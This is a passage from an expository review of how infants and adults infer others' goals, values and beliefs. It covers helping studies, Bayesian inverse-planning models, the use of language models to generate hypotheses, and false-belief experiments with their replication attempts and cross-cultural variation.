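In *Toddlers Prefer Agents Who Help Those Facing Harder Tasks*, 16-month-olds favoured a character that helped someone up a steep hill. They may have thought that this climber needed more help. Or they may have inferred, as the 10-month-olds did with the barriers, that a climber who attempts a steeper hill wants more strongly to reach the top.

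### Helping as a sign of caring

A helper may be kind to everyone or may care about one particular person. Pepe, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Infants use helping to infer the existence and strength of caring relationships*, tested which explanation infants aged 14 and 15 months infer. In the first three experiments, infants began by watching a character try to push a boulder up a hill while a second character helped it and a third hindered it. In the fourth, one character helped three others, A, B and C, three times each, but chose B over A and C over B when two of them needed help at once. Each experiment had 52 infants.

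| Who needed help in the test | One event and looking time | The other event and looking time |
|---|---|---|
| The original character | Hinderer helps: 20.9 s | Helper helps: 17.2 s |
| A new character | Hinderer helps: 19.4 s | Helper helps: 19.6 s |
| The original character and a new one | Helper chooses the new one: 18.0 s | Helper chooses the original: 18.3 s |
| A and C | Helper chooses A: 8.7 s | Helper chooses C: 7.4 s |

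Infants expected the helper to keep helping the same character but had no clear expectation about a new one. If they had thought the helper was generally kind, they should have been surprised when the hinderer helped the newcomer. Infants had never seen the helper choose between A and C, so the fourth result suggests that they can also rank how much a helper cares about different characters.

The third result fits less well. If infants think the helper cares about the original character, we might expect them to predict that it will choose that character over a stranger. Pepe and colleagues suggest that infants were interested to learn how much the helper cared about each character, whichever one it chose. This is possible, but the same suggestion could explain almost any null result. The fourth experiment was meant to address this, but each character always appeared in the same alley, so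 infants might have learned which alley the helper preferred to visit without thinking that it cared about anyone.

If infants do infer caring, they posit a variable that many adults value for its own sake. A man in hospital may be glad of his friend's daily visits, then feel hurt to learn that his family has been paying the friend to come, because he also wanted his friend to care about him. None of these experiments tests whether infants want to be cared about in this way.

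### Agents and social beings

Most studies of helping concern infants older than 10 months, and their age matters in a dispute about how infants understand people. Spelke argues that the core systems for agents and for social beings work separately in younger infants. In her view, these infants can see a person as acting on an object or as engaging with someone, but do not combine the two to understand a social goal such as cooperating or giving a gift. She thinks this changes near the end of the first year.

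Several findings fit her view. Ten-month-olds expect people in conversation to turn back toward each other after swapping places, but younger infants do not. At 9 months, infants smile at people who imitate their purposeless gestures, but not at people who imitate their actions on objects. Ten-month-olds are more willing to take objects from people who speak or sing in familiar ways, whereas younger infants take them from anyone.

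The original hill study seems to contradict Spelke, because helping is a social goal. She replies that infants may look at or reach for a helper out of curiosity, since the helper ended a series of failures and freed the climber to do something new. Spelke and Lindsey Powell have also suggested that infants see the helper as imitating the climber, because both move up the hill. Neither explanation requires infants to understand that the helper intends to help.

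Hamlin objects in *Core morality?* (2023) that young infants show a robust understanding of social goals and intentions, and argues that people have an early-emerging moral core. The large replication published the following year weakens this case because its infants, most of whom were younger than 10 months or only slightly older, showed no preference for the helper. It does not establish Spelke's view either, since infants might understand helping without preferring helpers. Much of Spelke's evidence also consists of younger infants failing to show an expectation, which they might do for many reasons.

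The studies with 11- and 14-month-olds cannot settle the disagreement, because both sides accept that infants of that age can understand social goals. Running the first of Pepe and colleagues' experiments on 7-month-olds would be more informative. If the younger infants also looked longer when the hinderer helped the original character, Spelke would have to explain how they could expect this without understanding what either character had been trying to do to the other.

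## Inferring goals by inverting a model of planning

Infants who watched a character jump over barriers seemed to infer how much the character wanted something from how hard it would work to get it. Researchers have studied the same kind of inference, called inverse planning, in adults. The researchers start with a mathematical model of how an agent with a particular goal would act, then invert it with Bayes' rule to infer the goal from the agent's actions.

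### Planning with costs and mistakes

A Markov decision problem describes an agent choosing a series of actions. It specifies the possible states of the world, the actions available in each state, how likely each action is to lead to each new state, and the cost of each action. For a woman crossing a park, the state is her position and the layout of the park, an action is a step in some direction, and the cost is the effort of the step. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action, not on how she got there. Her best plan is the one that reaches her goal at the lowest expected cost.

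People sometimes take a wrong turning, so these models assume that agents usually choose the best action but not always. The softmax rule makes this precise. Let C(a, g) be the total cost an agent expects to pay to reach goal g if it starts with action a. Then

P(a | g) = exp(−β × C(a, g)) / Σ exp(−β × C(a′, g))

where the sum covers every available action a′. The parameter β (beta) sets how reliably the agent picks the cheapest option. At zero it chooses at random, and at high values it almost never makes a mistake.

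An observer then applies Bayes' rule:

P(Goal | Actions, Environment) ∝ P(Actions | Goal, Environment) × P(Goal | Environment)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The observer calculates the right-hand side for each goal and scales the results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose the woman can step north or east, and might be heading for a café (A) or a bus stop (B). After a step north, the remaining cost is 4 to reach A and 6 to reach B. After a step east, these costs are reversed. With β at 1, she steps north with a probability of 0.88 if she wants A and 0.12 if she wants B. An observer who starts out thinking A and B equally likely will give A a probability of 0.88 after one step north and 0.98 after two such steps. With β at 0.25, the observer expects more mistakes and so learns less from the same steps, giving A probabilities of only 0.62 and 0.73.

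Now suppose she takes two steps north and then one east. She may still want the café and have made a mistake, or she may have changed her mind. If there is a 10% chance of a change of mind after each step, she is nine times as likely to have kept her goal as to have switched before the third step. But the step east is exp(2β) times as probable if she now wants the bus stop. With β at 2, that factor is about 55, and a change of mind is six times as likely as a mistake. With β at 0.25, the factor is only 1.6, and a mistake is more than five times as likely as a change of mind. Observers who assume more noise therefore need fewer goals to explain the same steps.

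### Aliens in a maze

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, tested whether adults infer goals in this way. Participants watched "aliens", drawn as small circles, move around a grid with three marked goals and a wall that sometimes had a gap in it. In the first experiment, 16 people saw 99 clips that stopped before the alien reached a goal, and rated how likely each goal was. The researchers compared their ratings with four models:

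- fixed goal: the alien has one goal and pursues it until it gets there;
- changing goal: the alien may switch to another goal after any step;
- subgoal: the alien may visit somewhere else on the way to its final goal;
- motion heuristic: the alien wants whatever it has just moved towards, whatever it did earlier.

In the second experiment, another 16 people saw a longer path and judged which goal the alien had in mind at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people watched an alien reach the same place from several starting points, then predicted whether it would take a direct or an indirect route from a new one. The table gives each model's correlation with people's average judgments.

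| Model | Judging the current goal | Judging an earlier goal | Predicting a new route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Changing goal | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Motion heuristic | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The motion heuristic did almost as well as the best model in the first experiment because most of the aliens' movements pointed clearly to one goal. The two models differed when an alien walked around a wall that had a gap, then took steps that fit goals A and B equally well. People rated A nearly twice as likely as B, since an alien that wanted B would have gone through the gap. Under the heuristic, the two goals were about equally likely. People were evidently considering a route the alien could have taken but didn't. Their ratings here are better evidence for inverse planning than the 0.01 difference between the models' correlations.

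The fixed-goal model fitted the first experiment best with β at 0.5, and the changing-goal model with β at 2. As in the park, a model that does not allow changes of mind can account for a detour only as a mistake, so it fits best with a lower β.

No single model matched people's judgments best in every experiment. The changing-goal model failed in the third because it predicted that an alien whose goal had changed before would keep changing it unpredictably. Baker and colleagues suggest that people choose the kind of goal that best explains all the behaviour they have seen. In each experiment, the model that made the aliens' paths most probable also best matched people's judgments. That fits the suggestion, but there were only three experiments, and the researchers had designed the third to make people think of subgoals. A stricter test would change the aliens' habits halfway through an experiment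 and check whether people's judgments changed to match.

### Food trucks and false hopes

The aliens knew the whole maze, but people often act without knowing what is out of sight. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) extended the model to such agents. In its main example, a student leaves his office to find lunch. Korean, Lebanese and Mexican food trucks visit the campus, but it has only two parking spaces. He can see the Korean truck in the nearer space. He walks past it and around a building, sees the Lebanese truck in the other space, and goes back to the Korean one.

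People infer that he likes Mexican food best, although there is no Mexican truck in the scene. He would not have walked past the Korean truck if it were his favourite, and he turned back when he saw the Lebanese truck, so he must have hoped to find the Mexican one. For one observation and one action, the model makes this inference as follows:

P(B0, B1, D, O, S | A) ∝ P(A | B1, D) × P(B1 | O, B0) × P(O | S) × P(B0, D, S)

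Here S is the situation, D is what the student wants, and O is what he sees. B0 and B1 are his beliefs before and after he sees it, and A is his action. The terms on the right-hand side, read from right to left, give the prior probability of his initial beliefs, his desires and the situation; what he can see from where he stands; how this changes his beliefs; and how likely he is to act as he did. Each step slightly reduces his reward, and he chooses by the softmax rule. This is called a partially observable Markov decision problem because he sees only part of the world.

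In the first experiment, 16 people rated what the student wanted and had believed in 73 scenarios. In the second, 176 people saw only the path of someone looking for one of three food carts, and had to work out where the carts were. They knew that he liked Afghan food best, then Burmese, then Colombian, and that the Afghan and Burmese carts might be closed. In one case, he looked at the northern spot, walked to check the western one, and came back to eat at the northern one. He would not have settled for Colombian food without checking the last spot, so the northern cart must have been Burmese. He stopped looking for Afghan food after seeing the western spot, so the Afghan cart must have been there, but closed. Most people inferred this arrangement, and the model did too.

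| Model | What the student wanted | What he believed | Where the carts were |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Agent already knows where everything is | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Motion heuristic | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

It makes sense that the model did poorly when it ignored the effort of walking, because a long detour is evidence of a strong desire only if detours take effort. The motion heuristic matched people's judgments about beliefs as well as the full model did. But it needed 10 weights fitted to people's answers in the first experiment and 48 in the second, and it still matched their judgments about the carts poorly.

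The full model's success with desires is less impressive than 0.91 suggests. The 73 scenarios fell into seven types, and within each type the model's predictions were almost unrelated to the small differences in people's ratings. Baker and colleagues also left out five scenarios in which the student's behaviour made no sense for a rational agent, although these could have shown what observers do when the assumption of rationality fails.

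People also use inferred goals to decide what to do. Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind*, had about 200 people play a treasure hunt. At each turn, players could move or, at a lower cost, watch another player who knew where useful objects were. In one example, players watched for about six steps when the other player's route would help them, but stopped after about four when she turned out to want a different treasure. The predictions of a model that inferred the other player's goal and weighed the cost of watching had a correlation of 0.83 with how long people watched.

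### Separating what people want from what they find hard

In the maze and food-truck studies, every step in a given direction took the same effort. In real life, the effort an action takes depends on who is doing it. If a colleague never takes the biscuits on the top shelf, she may dislike biscuits or be unable to reach them. If she takes some as soon as they are on the table, she probably couldn't reach the shelf.

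Julian Jara-Ettinger and colleagues call this kind of reasoning the naive utility calculus. In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025) summarise it as the expectation, among both children and adults, that others will maximise rewards and minimise costs. An observer can therefore treat a plan's utility as its reward minus its cost, and infer both from what someone does.

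Jara-Ettinger and colleagues tested this with an astronaut who crosses coloured terrain to reach a space station and can collect care packages on the way. Participants judge how hard each terrain is to cross and how much the astronaut wants each package. Suppose she crosses five white squares, at a cost of 1 each, to avoid two purple squares. The two purple squares must have a total cost of more than 5. If she later crosses two purple squares just to pick up a package, the package must be worth more than 5 to her. The observer needs the cost inferred from the first choice to work out the reward from the second. With a softmax rule, these limits hold only probabilistically, since either choice might have been a mistake.

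To learn what people value, an observer has to consider how much effort their actions take. Someone who rarely visits her mother may care little about her or may find the journey exhausting, and an observer who only counts the visits can't tell which.

### Wanting what someone else wants

Ullman, Baker and colleagues, in *Help or Hinder*, used the same approach for social goals. They define a helper's reward in terms of another agent's reward:

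helper's reward = ρ × (other agent's expected reward) − cost of the helper's action

The number ρ (rho) is positive for a helper and negative for a hinderer, and its size measures how much the agent cares about the other's success or failure. Suppose a flower is worth 10 to a small agent, and a large agent could raise the small agent's chance of reaching it from 40% to 90% by moving a boulder. The small agent's expected reward would rise by 5. If the effort of moving the boulder offsets a reward of 2 for the large agent, moving it is worthwhile only if ρ is more than 0.4. Anyone who sees the large agent move the boulder, and can rule out other motives, can infer that its ρ is above 0.4. The 14-month-olds who seemed to rank how much a helper cared about different characters may have made a simpler inference of this kind.

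Twenty adults watched clips of a small and a large agent in a maze with a flower and a tree, and judged whether the large one wanted the flower or the tree, or wanted to help or hinder the small one. The planning model's correlation with their judgments was 0.86 for helping and 0.81 for hindering. A model based on ten visual cues, such as the distance between the agents, had correlations of only 0.67 and 0.66, though it did slightly better than the planning model when the goal was the flower or the tree. When the researchers fitted the cue-based model to scenes without a moving boulder, its correlation with judgments about scenes with one was only 0.42. This is what we would expect if helping is an abstract relation between two agents' rewards, because pushing someone, clearing her path and getting out of her way can all help her but look very different.

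When the large agent pushed the small one towards a flower it was about to reach anyway, people saw this as help. In the planning model, the push was only weak evidence of helping, because a helper could have saved the effort by staying put. Ullman and colleagues also note that people help others towards goals they will probably never reach, which their formula does not explain. People may think of helping partly as joining in or showing support, whether or not it changes the outcome.

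On this account, a helper values a latent variable in her model of another person, and she can be wrong about it. A man might buy his wife opera tickets because he thinks she loves opera. He wants her to enjoy the evening, so he fails by his own standards if she is bored. She may in turn think about what he believes she likes. *Help or Hinder* covers only the first level of such reasoning. *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (2026) argues that probabilistic programs (computer programs that make random choices) suit deeper levels better than a fixed network of causes and effects, because a program can contain a model of one person that contains a model of another.

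### Small worlds and ready-made lists of goals

These studies all took place in small artificial worlds, and the researchers usually told participants which goals were possible, which no one does for observers in real life. If the woman in the park is following her dog, which has run north, an observer who considers only the café and the bus stop will still be 98% sure after two steps that she wants the café. Considering more goals makes the calculation harder because the observer has to work out a plan for each one. *MindZero* (2026) points out that in real settings the number of hypotheses can be infinite. Researchers also have to specify by hand how the world responds to actions, which *CEMIR vs. FISER* (2026) describes as an obstacle to interpreting open-ended instructions.

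Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, show how much depends on getting these assumptions right. They simulated pedestrians walking to one of 24 places, and compared an inverse planner with a neural network that had learned from examples. Halfway along the route, both identified the destination about 35% of the time. By the end, the inverse planner was right 93% of the time and the network 56%. But the inverse planner assumed that pedestrians take nearly the shortest route, which was true because the researchers had programmed them to. The network also needed a list of the 24 places, because it learned from labels that gave each pedestrian's desires and beliefs about them. Nobody has such labels for real people.

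The assumption of rationality can also mislead an observer. Suppose a man wants to stop gambling but goes to a betting shop every Friday. An inverse planner given only his movements will infer that he wants to gamble. Even unlimited observations of a person's behaviour might not be enough to separate his goals from his irrationality.

Baker and colleagues accept that people often fail to maximise expected utility, but they intend their model to describe the observer. People may expect others to be more rational than they are, which could be why experiments that reveal irrational choices seem so surprising. If so, the model's correlation of 0.91 with observers' judgments is good evidence about which goals people attribute to others, but not about whether others have those goals.

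### Letting language models suggest the goals

Recent work uses language models to generate the hypotheses and likelihoods that researchers used to write by hand. Gelpí and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o list 20 hypotheses about someone's taste in restaurants and estimate how likely each of the person's moves would be under each hypothesis. They then applied Bayes' rule in a separate calculation. In one test, the person walked towards a Japanese restaurant, found it closed, and went back to a Chinese one instead of a Mexican one. The combined method assigned a 48% probability to the hypothesis that the person preferred Japanese food, then Chinese, then Mexican. GPT-4o assigned it 1% when asked for the probabilities directly. If the Japanese restaurant was open and the person turned back anyway, the combined method assigned the hypothesis only 0.3%.

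They also tried a more open-ended case, in which a simulated office worker called Alice chose a meal on four occasions. She had Thai food once, and other food three times for reasons such as illness or a lack of options. The combined method gave a total probability of 37% to her real preferences, Thai and Indian food. Direct questioning gave them 5% and gave 62% to her liking plain or comfort food. The combined method did better because it estimated how likely Alice would be to eat plain food if she preferred Thai, which is very likely when only plain food is available.

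In *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025) used a language model, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, to turn an experiment's instructions and pictures into a small program describing the world and the agent. A Bayesian inverse planner then used that program to infer the agent's mental states. The table gives correlations with people's judgments in the food-truck and astronaut experiments.

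| Method | Truck: beliefs | Truck: desires | Astronaut: rewards | Astronaut: costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash answers directly | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| OpenAI's o3 answers directly | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| Gemini writes the program, then answers | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.20 | −0.08 |
| Gemini writes the program, inverse planner answers | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.75 |

The last two rows start from the same kind of program, so the improvement comes from the Bayesian inference, not from a better description of the scene. But these language models are old by the standards of late 2026, and a newer one might need less help. The method also relied on instructions that spelled out every possible action and on scenes it could read one grid square at a time.

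Researchers differ over how much of the calculation to keep as a separate step. In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026), a language model helps a robot work out what its human partner is trying to build. It predicts what the person would do under each candidate goal, then compares these predictions with what the person did. *MindZero* removes the separate step by training a model to produce hypotheses and their probabilities directly.

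Because language models learn from what people write, they tend to propose hypotheses in terms that people use, such as "she likes Thai food". This could help an outsider who doesn't know which variables people posit. But Gelpí and colleagues point out that a language model may also propose stereotypes. Bayes' rule can't correct for this if the true explanation isn't among the proposed hypotheses.

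### Predicting values that nobody has shown

Even a perfect list of the goals inferred from people's behaviour would be incomplete, because people care about many things that their behaviour never reveals. Paul de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, calls this the value generalisation problem. He has never had to flee a scorpion in his bedroom, so nobody could have learned from his actions that he doesn't want one there. Yet he is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, about whom he knows almost nothing, doesn't want one either.

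His explanation is that most values derive from other values. The cousin presumably values her health and thinks that scorpions threaten it. An observer can therefore infer one value from another, just as an inverse planner infers a goal from an action. If Miriam gets a flu shot, we can infer that she wants to avoid flu and predict that she would want to avoid sitting next to someone who has it. We could not make that prediction if we concluded only that she likes being vaccinated.

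De Font-Reaulx proposes a formula for the value of an outcome o to a person:

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x)

Here r(o) is how much she values o for its own sake. Impact(o, x) is how much she believes o changes the expected value she gets from another outcome x. Suppose Miriam gives flu a value of −100 and staying well a value of 0. She thinks her chance of flu is 15% without the vaccine and 5% with it. The vaccine raises her expected value from −15 to −5, so its impact is 10. If she thought she was already immune, its impact would be 0.

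The sum in the formula should cover only the direct effects of o. If flu would also make Miriam miss work, the value of avoiding flu already includes the value of not missing work, so counting both would count the missed work twice. The formula also assumes that values add up, which fails for things people want only in combination, such as a left glove and a right glove.

A more serious difficulty is that the formula takes r(o) as given. It works well for scorpions, because nearly everyone values health and the rest follows from beliefs about scorpions, but it does not work for the grandmother's ring. Swapping the ring for a perfect copy changes nothing else the owner cares about, so the impact is zero and her preference for the original depends entirely on r. We might guess that preference if she also treasures her grandmother's letters, but we would be inferring it from similarity, which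 the formula does not cover. De Font-Reaulx is right that human values are more predictable than a long list of them suggests, but his method is least useful for the things people value for their own sake.

He offers no experiment, and the scorpion example has a simpler explanation. Perhaps he just assumes that Macron's cousin is like everyone else. To separate the two explanations, researchers could tell participants about a woman with an unusual belief, such as that a scorpion in the bedroom keeps illness away, and ask whether she would want one. Participants who infer values from other values should say yes, because they know she wants to be healthy, while those who rely on what is typical should say no. If most said yes, that would be good evidence that people reason as he describes. Researchers could give a language model the same test.

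The same example shows that an observer has to know what a person believes as well as what she values. De Font-Reaulx asks what an AI system should do for someone who wants to smoke only because she thinks it is harmless. Suppose she gets 5 units of pleasure from smoking, and serious lung disease would be worth −100 to her. She thinks smoking makes no difference to her risk, so she values it at 5. If it actually raises her risk by 14 percentage points, she would value it at −9 with accurate beliefs. The formula gives both numbers but does not determine which one the AI system should act on.

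## Beliefs, knowledge and experience

Most everyday beliefs are true, so an observer can usually predict what people will do from the facts alone. Considering their beliefs changes the prediction only when those beliefs are false, as with a smoker who thinks smoking is harmless, or the animated circle that was looking away when someone removed the rectangle.

Suppose a girl sees her father's keys being moved from the hook by the door to a drawer, and he then wants to go out. She might track only where the keys are, or whether he knows where they are, or where he thinks they are. The table shows where she would expect him to look in each case.

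| What the girl keeps track of | If her father saw the keys move | If he did not |
|---|---|---|
| Where the keys are | Drawer | Drawer |
| Whether he knows where they are | Drawer | No clear expectation |
| Where he thinks they are | Drawer | Hook |

Only a false belief separates all three, so it became the standard test of whether children have a theory of mind, the everyday understanding of people in terms of beliefs, desires and other mental states.

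### Maxi's chocolate

Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published the classic task in 1983. A boy called Maxi puts his chocolate in a kitchen cupboard and goes out. While he is away, his mother moves it to a drawer. The experimenter asks where Maxi will look when he comes back. According to the summary in PsychTable's *Theory of Mind*, none of the 3-year-olds answered correctly in both of two such stories, compared with 57% of children aged 4 to 6 and 86% of those aged 6 to 9. The 4- to 6-year-olds who made mistakes usually remembered where the object had first been, so poor memory was not the main problem.

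Children who understood Maxi's mistake could also reason from it. If he wanted to mislead a rival, they usually said he would send the rival to the drawer, where the chocolate really was. If he wanted to help a friend, he would send the friend to the empty cupboard.

Wellman, Cross and Watson (2001), in *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development*, combined 178 studies of this kind. For the best-controlled tests of other people's beliefs, they fitted the formula

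ln(p / (1 − p)) = 0.09 × (age in months) − 3.96

where p is the proportion of correct answers and ln is the natural logarithm. At 44 months the right-hand side is zero, so children answer correctly half the time. A year later it is 1.08, and they are right about 75% of the time. Children of 30 months were wrong more than 80% of the time. If they had merely been confused, they would have been right about half the time, so they were probably answering according to where the chocolate was.

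Young children make the same mistake about their own past beliefs. In one version of the task, a child opens a crayon box and finds sweets in it, and the experimenter asks the child what she had thought was inside. Children were about as bad at reporting their own earlier beliefs as at working out someone else's.

Wellman and colleagues used the data to compare two explanations. On the conceptual-change account, 3-year-olds don't yet understand that a belief can misrepresent the world. On the early-competence account, they do understand it, but the task makes too many other demands on them. Some changes to the task helped. At an age when children were otherwise right 50% of the time, they were right about 66% of the time when the story presented the move as a trick, and 68% when someone had eaten the chocolate or taken it away. But these changes helped older children just as much, and no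 combination of them brought the youngest children above chance. Wellman and colleagues took this as evidence of conceptual change.

The argument is weaker than it looks. Suppose 3-year-olds understand beliefs but find it hard to set aside what they know about the chocolate, and get steadily better at this with age. If each change to the task made the question easier by the same amount at every age, the results would look much the same. In their reply, *Minds, Modules, and Meta‐Analysis*, Scholl and Leslie (2001) argued that we learn nothing new from the meta-analysis about the mechanisms behind theory of mind.

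Self-control seems to matter when children reason about false beliefs. In *Relations between false belief understanding and executive function in early childhood*, Devine and Hughes pooled 102 studies with 9,994 children aged 3 to 6. They found a moderate association between understanding false beliefs and executive function, which includes the ability to hold back a first response. Children may need executive function to give the right answer, or to learn about beliefs in the first place.

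Passing the test is not perfect evidence of understanding either. Many 4- and 5-year-olds who pass it fail an apparently easier version in which Maxi watches the chocolate move. Perhaps they follow a rule that people who have been away get things wrong. Rakoczy and Oktay-Gür (2020) instead favour the explanation that the question is so easy that older children suspect a trick.

### Signs of belief in infancy

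In *Do 15-Month-Old Infants Understand False Beliefs?*, Onishi and Baillargeon (2005) reported that infants could pass a version of the false-belief test with no questions. They showed 56 infants a woman hiding a toy slice of watermelon in a green box. The toy then moved to a yellow box, either in front of her or while she could not see it. In other versions, it stayed in the green box or moved to the yellow box and back. The woman then reached into one of the boxes. Infants looked longer when she reached into the box that did not match her belief about where the toy was, whether that belief was true or false.

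An infant could do this by learning that people look for things where they last saw them. Onishi and Baillargeon thought this unlikely, partly because infants also seemed to take account of beliefs that people formed in other ways. Jin, Kim and colleagues later found evidence for this in *Fourteen- to Eighteen-Month-Old Infants Use Explicit Linguistic Information* (2019). In their experiment, a woman didn't see a ball move from a box to a cup, but someone told her, "The ball is in the cup!" Infants looked longer if she then reached for the box, although that was where she had last seen the ball.

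Another worry is that the infants recognised only that the woman didn't know where the toy was. Young children often expect an ignorant person to choose the wrong place, and in the watermelon experiment the wrong place was also where she thought the toy was. Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007), in *Action Anticipation through Attribution of False Belief By Two-Year-Olds*, avoided this problem by removing the object, so that both places were wrong. Toddlers of about 25 months watched films of a woman behind two windows, each with a box in front of it. A puppet hid a ball in one of the boxes, and when the windows lit up, the woman reached through the window above that box. In the test film, the puppet removed the ball while she was looking away. When the windows lit up again, 17 of 20 toddlers looked first at the window above the box where she would have thought the ball was.

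### What happened when others tried

Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021), in *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, repeated the study in Copenhagen and Budapest with almost the same films. Two of the original researchers took part. In a practice trial, the woman had seen where the ball was, and the main analysis included only toddlers who looked at the correct window in that trial.

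| | Original study | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Toddlers tested | 36 | 160 |
| Correct first look when the woman knew where the ball was | 20 of 31 | 49 of 90 |
| Correct first look when she had a false belief | 17 of 20 | 22 of 49 |

Toddlers in the replication did no better than chance even when they did not need to think about beliefs. The films failed to make them predict anything, so the result is not evidence that 2-year-olds lack an understanding of belief. It also casts doubt on the original practice trial. In that trial 20 of 31 toddlers passed, which is not reliably more than half, so some of those who passed may have been guessing.

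Kampis and colleagues think the original result may have been due to chance. Random looking would produce a result as lopsided as 17 out of 20 only about once in 400 experiments, but such flukes are more likely to be published than the many experiments that find no effect. FORRT's *Action Anticipation Through Attribution of False Belief by 2-Year*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists three attempts to repeat the study, all of which failed.

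Adults have trouble with such films too. Kulke, Wübker and Rakoczy (2019), in *Is implicit Theory of Mind real but hard to detect?*, made new ones in which the woman was looking for chocolate. They excluded 58 of the 217 adults for not looking longer at the correct window in the last practice trial. Among the rest, first looks in the main false-belief tests were at chance. Adults know that people can be mistaken, so if they fail these tests, the method is probably at fault.

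Results from other methods are mixed. Powell, Hobbs and colleagues, in *Replications of implicit theory of mind tasks with varying representational demands*, tested 94 infants of about 18 months with a toy tiger and two boxes. One experimenter put the tiger in a box and left, and a second moved it to the other box and locked both. When the first experimenter came back and tugged at the empty box, 63% of the infants went first to the box that held the tiger. They may have understood that she didn't know where it was, or they may just have wanted the tiger themselves. Powell and colleagues didn't run a version in which she sees the tiger move, which would separate these explanations.

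They also tested 18-month-olds with tasks based on the watermelon experiment and found no sign that the infants expected the woman to search where she thought the object was. The infants looked for about the same length of time whichever box she reached into, which matches the prediction given in the middle row of the first table. Powell and colleagues suggest that infants of this age may keep track of what other people know without consistently representing what those people believe.

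### Knowledge without false beliefs

Testing that suggestion requires a simpler experiment, which a large international collaboration called ManyBabies 2 ran. Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues (2025), in *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults*, tested only whether people's eye movements differ depending on whether an agent knows something. The collaborators included Baillargeon and several researchers whose replications had failed, so it is harder to blame the design on one side of the dispute.

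The eye movements of 703 adults clearly distinguished an agent's knowledge from ignorance, but those of 521 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months did not. In pilot studies, toddlers had looked ahead to where an agent would go when they needed to consider only its goal, so the films could at least prompt predictions.

Toddlers may not yet take account of what others know, at least without prompting (the competence reading). Or they may do so, but keeping track of the agent, the object and what the agent has seen leaves them too little attention to look ahead soon enough (the performance reading). Schuwerk and colleagues leave the question open. Powell and colleagues provide some support for the performance reading, having fully replicated an earlier finding that 2-year-olds respond to other people's ignorance. Zimmer (2025), in *Implicit Theory of Mind in Neurotypical and Neurodivergent Social Cognitive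 Development*, also found that 27-month-olds distinguished "know" from "think" and favoured what a speaker claimed to know. But a child could learn that "know" marks reliable information without keeping track of who has seen what.

Infants may also pass some belief tests because they misremember where an object is. In *Altercentric Memory Error at 9 Months But Correct Object Memory*, Tebbe, Rothmaler and colleagues (2025) showed infants an object that moved from one hiding place to another while an onlooker's view was blocked. Judging by their pupils, 9-month-olds expected the object to be where the onlooker had last seen it, whereas 18-month-olds expected it to be where it really was. If the younger infants had lost track of the move, they could predict a mistaken person's search from their own memory of where the object was, without a separate variable for the person's belief. However,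 their memory errors did not predict whether they correctly anticipated the onlooker's reach. Tebbe and colleagues regard pupil size as a particularly reliable and sensitive measure of surprise, but Michel and colleagues found no pupil response to unexpected events at about the same age.

Understanding beliefs also requires understanding that they belong to particular people. Infants of 13 months seem to understand that different people can have different goals, but in *Infants Generalize Beliefs Across Individuals*, Burnside and colleagues (2020) found that 16-month-olds did not treat beliefs as specific to one person. An infant who expects everyone to share one person's mistaken belief is probably not attributing beliefs as adults do.

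The evidence that children posit beliefs is strong from about age 4, and a little earlier with easier measures. Barone, Wenzel and colleagues, for instance, replicated an older study of how children of about 40 months look and act when someone has a false belief. Before age 3, the positive findings are too fragile to rely on, but the failures don't show that the ability is missing, because they are hard to interpret.

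### Beliefs in different societies

Children in every society researchers have studied closely seem to learn eventually that people can be mistaken, but the age at which they learn it varies. Wellman and colleagues estimate that at an age when American children are right half the time on tests of this, Australian children are right 69% of the time and Japanese children 40%. Baka children, from a hunter-gatherer society in Africa, and Quechua-speaking children in Peru improved with age at a similar rate. David Liu and colleagues (2008) compared Chinese and North American children and found that the age of success differed by two years or more between some communities.

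The order of the steps also varies. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, preschoolers in North America and Europe usually learn that people can have different beliefs before they learn that someone can lack knowledge. In China, Japan and Singapore, children learn these in the opposite order. This may be because Chinese parents talk to their children more about knowing, and American parents more about thinking. Deaf children with hearing parents often reach the same steps years late, sometimes not until adolescence, probably because they miss much of what people around them say about thoughts and feelings.

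In many Pacific societies, people say that nobody can know what someone else thinks or feels, and they avoid guessing aloud. The anthropologists Joel Robbins and Alan Rumsey drew attention to this view in 2008 and called it the opacity of other minds. Andreas Mayer and Birgit Träuble gave a false-belief task to more than 300 children in Samoa, where adults often express this view. Most children did not pass until about age 8, and about a third of those aged 10 to 13 still failed. Yet Tara Callaghan and colleagues had earlier found that most 5-year-olds passed a simpler task in five countries, including Samoa.

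The two studies used different procedures, which might explain their different results. A child who has learned that it is rude to speculate about other people's thoughts may also answer badly when a stranger asks her to. Mayer and Träuble's result is therefore weak evidence that older Samoan children do not posit beliefs.

Someone who holds the opacity doctrine, and says that her neighbour's thoughts are unknowable, still supposes that the neighbour has thoughts. She posits the same latent variable as an American does, but thinks that people cannot, or should not, infer its value. This could matter to anyone trying to help her. An American might be grateful to a friend who guesses what she wants before she says it, while someone who holds the opacity doctrine might feel that the friend had intruded.

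### Minds that feel

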